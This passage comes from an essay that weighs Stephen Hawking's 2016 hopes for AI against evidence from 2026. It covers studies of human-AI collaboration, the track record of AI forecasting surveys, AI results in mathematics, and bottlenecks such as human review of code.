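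They found augmentation but, on average, no synergy. They measured the effects with Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI pairs did better than the person alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23, a small effect. AI usually helped people, but on average, using only the stronger of the two would have worked better.

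When the person was better alone than the AI, working together added 0.46 to the better score, but when the AI was better alone, working together lowered the better score by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 69. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems studied, and the likely explanation for the difference is that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI's advice.

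The hotel reviews show why the comparison with AI alone is needed. Participants improved by 14 points, but they would have improved by 18 if they had simply copied the AI's answers. We can't tell amplification from replacement if we compare people only with their unaided selves. As AI gets better, the gain measured this way is likely to grow, but it will show less about the person.

These results are already dated, since the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In the fewer tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, a person and an AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out work that neither a person nor an AI could do alone. That is a serious omission when assessing Hawking's claim, because he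 was talking about achievements beyond what people can now foresee.

A newer study of medical diagnosis was more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and by AI systems, for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined the two were significantly more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone. People and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Adding a single AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding people to a group of models.

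This is evidence that human judgement can still add something to a machine's. It is also amplification in Engelbart's sense, where the system gains the ability. A doctor whose opinion goes into the pool need not become better at diagnosis.

To find out whether a person's own mind has gained anything, researchers would also need to test the person again without the AI. A student who has learned from an AI tutor should then do better than before, while one who let the AI do the work may do worse. Neither the meta-analysis nor the diagnosis study includes such a test, though it would be the best way to address the medallists' worry about training.

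## Whether the results were unpredictable, and whether the promised benefits have come

Ten years after the launch speech, we can test only part of its hopeful paragraph. Hawking hedged most of it with "perhaps", "could be" and "surely we will aim", so those sentences could still be true if the benefits never came. Only two claims could turn out wrong: that we "cannot predict" what we might achieve with AI, and that every aspect of our lives "will be transformed".

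Hawking could consistently predict that AI would change a great deal while saying that nobody could predict what people would achieve with it. In the same way, someone who teaches a girl to read can be sure that it will change her life without knowing which books she will read.

Forecasters make the same kind of prediction about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. So they thought it 70 per cent likely that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, without having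 to say what it would have done. Their opinions can't prove Hawking right, but both their predictions and his are coherent.

Hawking's prediction that "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed" is too sweeping, because a technology can matter as much as electricity and still leave parts of life much as they were. He also gave no date, so nobody can show that he was wrong, only that his prediction hasn't come true yet. The changes may also be a mixture of good and bad. In the same survey, 73 per cent of experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at solving problems over the next 20 years, which is close to what Hawking meant by amplified minds, but 68 per cent expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public was much less hopeful about problem-solving, at 49 per cent, and equally pessimistic about relationships.

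"We cannot predict" could mean that nobody can foresee the details. That is almost certainly true, especially of discoveries, since anyone who could have described a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2016 would already have had one. The phrase could also mean that no useful forecast is possible. We can test this stronger claim, because several hundred AI researchers made forecasts in the year of the speech.

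### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied. Among other things, they asked when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. They turned each person's answers into a probability curve, averaged the curves and took as the forecast the year in which the averaged probability reached 50 per cent. Each person answered only some of the questions, so a typical forecast is based on answers from 30 or 40 people.

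Levermore (2023) checked which of the tasks AI could do by February 2023. The table compares five of the forecasts with his findings and with the situation in late 2026.

| Task | Even odds by | What happened | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026, though people chose them | Far too slow |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Well within reach of AI that solves open research problems | Far too slow |
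| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Easy for current models | About right, or a little slow |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Levermore judged it feasible by February 2023 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Levermore judged it still not feasible in February 2023 | Too fast |

The forecast for research mathematics was about 33 years too late. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a large batch of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of these as fully solved, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. A computer had checked complete proofs for 42 per cent. The Riemann proof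 followed six weeks later.

Even so, the comparison is inexact. Grace and colleagues had asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, "including generating the theorems to prove". "Autonomously" fits fairly well, since *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. "Routinely" is harder to judge. The model made progress on only about one problem in eleven, but many of the problems were much harder than a journal would require. People supplied the problems, so the model did not have to come up with the theorems. A strict judge could therefore say that AI has not reached the milestone, but it would still be hard to argue that the researchers predicted the right decade.

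The researchers had not ruled out an early success, however. Levermore lists the median answers of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. The year given for a 10 per cent chance was 2026 for research mathematics and 2031 for the Putnam contest. AI reached the research goal at about its 10 per cent date and the Putnam goal before its 10 per cent date.

Other definitions also make the forecasts hard to grade. The school essay had to pass "plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looked for copied text. Teachers now also use software that looks for signs of machine writing, and the survey question was written without this in mind. The researchers gave even odds that AI could write a story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list by 2049. That forecast is almost impossible to grade because a book's sales also depend on the author's name and the publisher's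 advertising.

Taken together, the forecasts were more accurate than the mathematics suggests. Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by early 2023, and he counted ten that were. He also calculated their Brier score, which was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and forecasting 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

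That is a modest success. AI mastered ten of the 32 tasks, or 31 per cent, and giving every task a 31 per cent chance would also have scored 0.21. But that would have required knowing how many tasks AI would master, which the researchers had got roughly right. They also had some idea of which tasks AI would master first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, which he did only once, the score worsened to 0.31. Their main mistakes were about particular fields. AI advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. They predicted the overall amount of progress better than they predicted which abilities AI would gain, which is much the same distinction as Hawking's.

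Forecasts for the distant future look less useful. In 2016 the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports nearly the same date, 2060, from a 2019 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got 2060 again in 2022, but in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. When they asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The forecasts for research mathematics hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, although OpenAI's release was only three years away.

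People make better predictions over a year or so. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, checked predictions made for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the analysis. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on standard tests of AI, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention. But even short-range forecasts can quickly become outdated. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take skilled humans up to 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

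So the strong reading of "cannot predict" is wrong. People can make useful predictions about AI a year ahead, and they can roughly estimate the amount of progress over six or seven years. The strong reading is much closer to the truth about which abilities will arrive, and when, over several decades. All these forecasts are about what AI can do, while Hawking was talking about what people might achieve with it, which also depends on many other things.

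### Disease, poverty and damage to nature

People have not eradicated disease or poverty, and Hawking never said they would have by now. Eradicating a disease means ending all cases everywhere, permanently. People have done this to only one human disease, smallpox, in the late 1970s, almost two centuries after Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine. For most of that time, they knew how to prevent smallpox but lacked the money, supplies and cooperation to do it everywhere.

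AI is most obviously useful for the parts of medicine that depend on knowledge. In the Max Planck Society's diagnosis study, people and AI together diagnosed written cases more accurately than either did alone. But a better diagnosis helps a patient only if a treatment exists and she can get it. To measure how much AI improves health, researchers would need to compare both diagnostic accuracy and patients' outcomes with and without it.

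AI's effect on poverty is hard to separate from a decline that began long before it. The share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell by more than half between 1990 and 2015, largely because incomes rose in China and elsewhere in Asia, and today's AI had nothing to do with that. We can credit AI with a further fall only if poverty falls faster in places that adopted AI early than in otherwise similar places that adopted it later. Poverty also depends on who receives the gains. AI could make a country much richer while its poorest people lose their work, and Hawking expected "great disruption to our economy".

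Hawking's hope for nature was the most modest of the three, since he spoke of undoing only "some of the damage". Still, undoing damage is harder than doing less of it. A program that helps a power station burn less gas slows the harm, but it doesn't take any carbon dioxide out of the air. AI also does harm, because the data centres that train and run it use a great deal of electricity, much of it from coal and gas in many countries. A fair account would subtract those emissions from whatever AI saves, and would count only savings that people would not have made anyway. It would also include uses that could raise emissions, such as finding oil more cheaply.

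### From more intelligence to better outcomes

Hawking's argument relies on the idea that if intelligence produced our past achievements, more intelligence will produce more achievements. Software is a good test of this because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier.

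The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. With all three, developers made 180 per cent more "commits" (saved batches of changes to the code), but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and issued only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common on four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

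The likely explanation is that people still have to check the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues measure how easily AI's output can stand in for this human effort by a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. As a simplified example, suppose that software needs code (C) and human checking (H) in equal measure, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output is:

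Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises C to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, and H stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to only 1.26. The equal weights are for illustration, and the model in the paper has several stages, but in both cases, past a certain point, more code adds almost nothing to output unless someone can check it.

Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. They can't tell whether new apps have few users because the apps are poor or because people take time to find them. They also warn that the figures may not apply to other fields. Still, generative AI is furthest advanced in software, so it's striking that so much of the gain is lost before it reaches users.

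Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They call finding the bottleneck "only the *starting point* of analysis", and the next step is to ask whether researchers could test some drugs by computer simulation, or whether regulators could work differently.

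This is compatible with "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and both changed daily life enormously. They reject the idea that capable AI will remove every obstacle by itself. They would expect the transformation to come more slowly than the technology, and partly through reforms people have to make themselves.

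Others think that AI will remove many of these limits once it does the research. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers on the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later, while Eli Lifland expected automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence two years after that. In 2016, by contrast, researchers had expected the full automation of their own job to take roughly a century.

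If this is right, the software bottleneck may be temporary. If AI could check code as well as it writes it, its work would no longer have to wait for people, and Demirer and colleagues accept that better models could loosen the constraint this way. Some evidence suggests that AI is not yet capable enough. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. But they plan to repeat the test with better models, and the 2016 forecast for mathematics is a reason not to assume the result will stay the same for long.

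The reply is strongest for problems that persist because people lack skill, and weaker for those that require time or agreement. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, researchers have to follow patients for ten years, unless they find a reliable early sign. Ending poverty requires governments and voters to agree on who gets what, and a cleverer plan doesn't guarantee that they will.

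The quickest way past a human bottleneck is often to remove the human, so the benefits might come sooner only because AI had replaced people's thinking instead of amplifying it as Hawking described.
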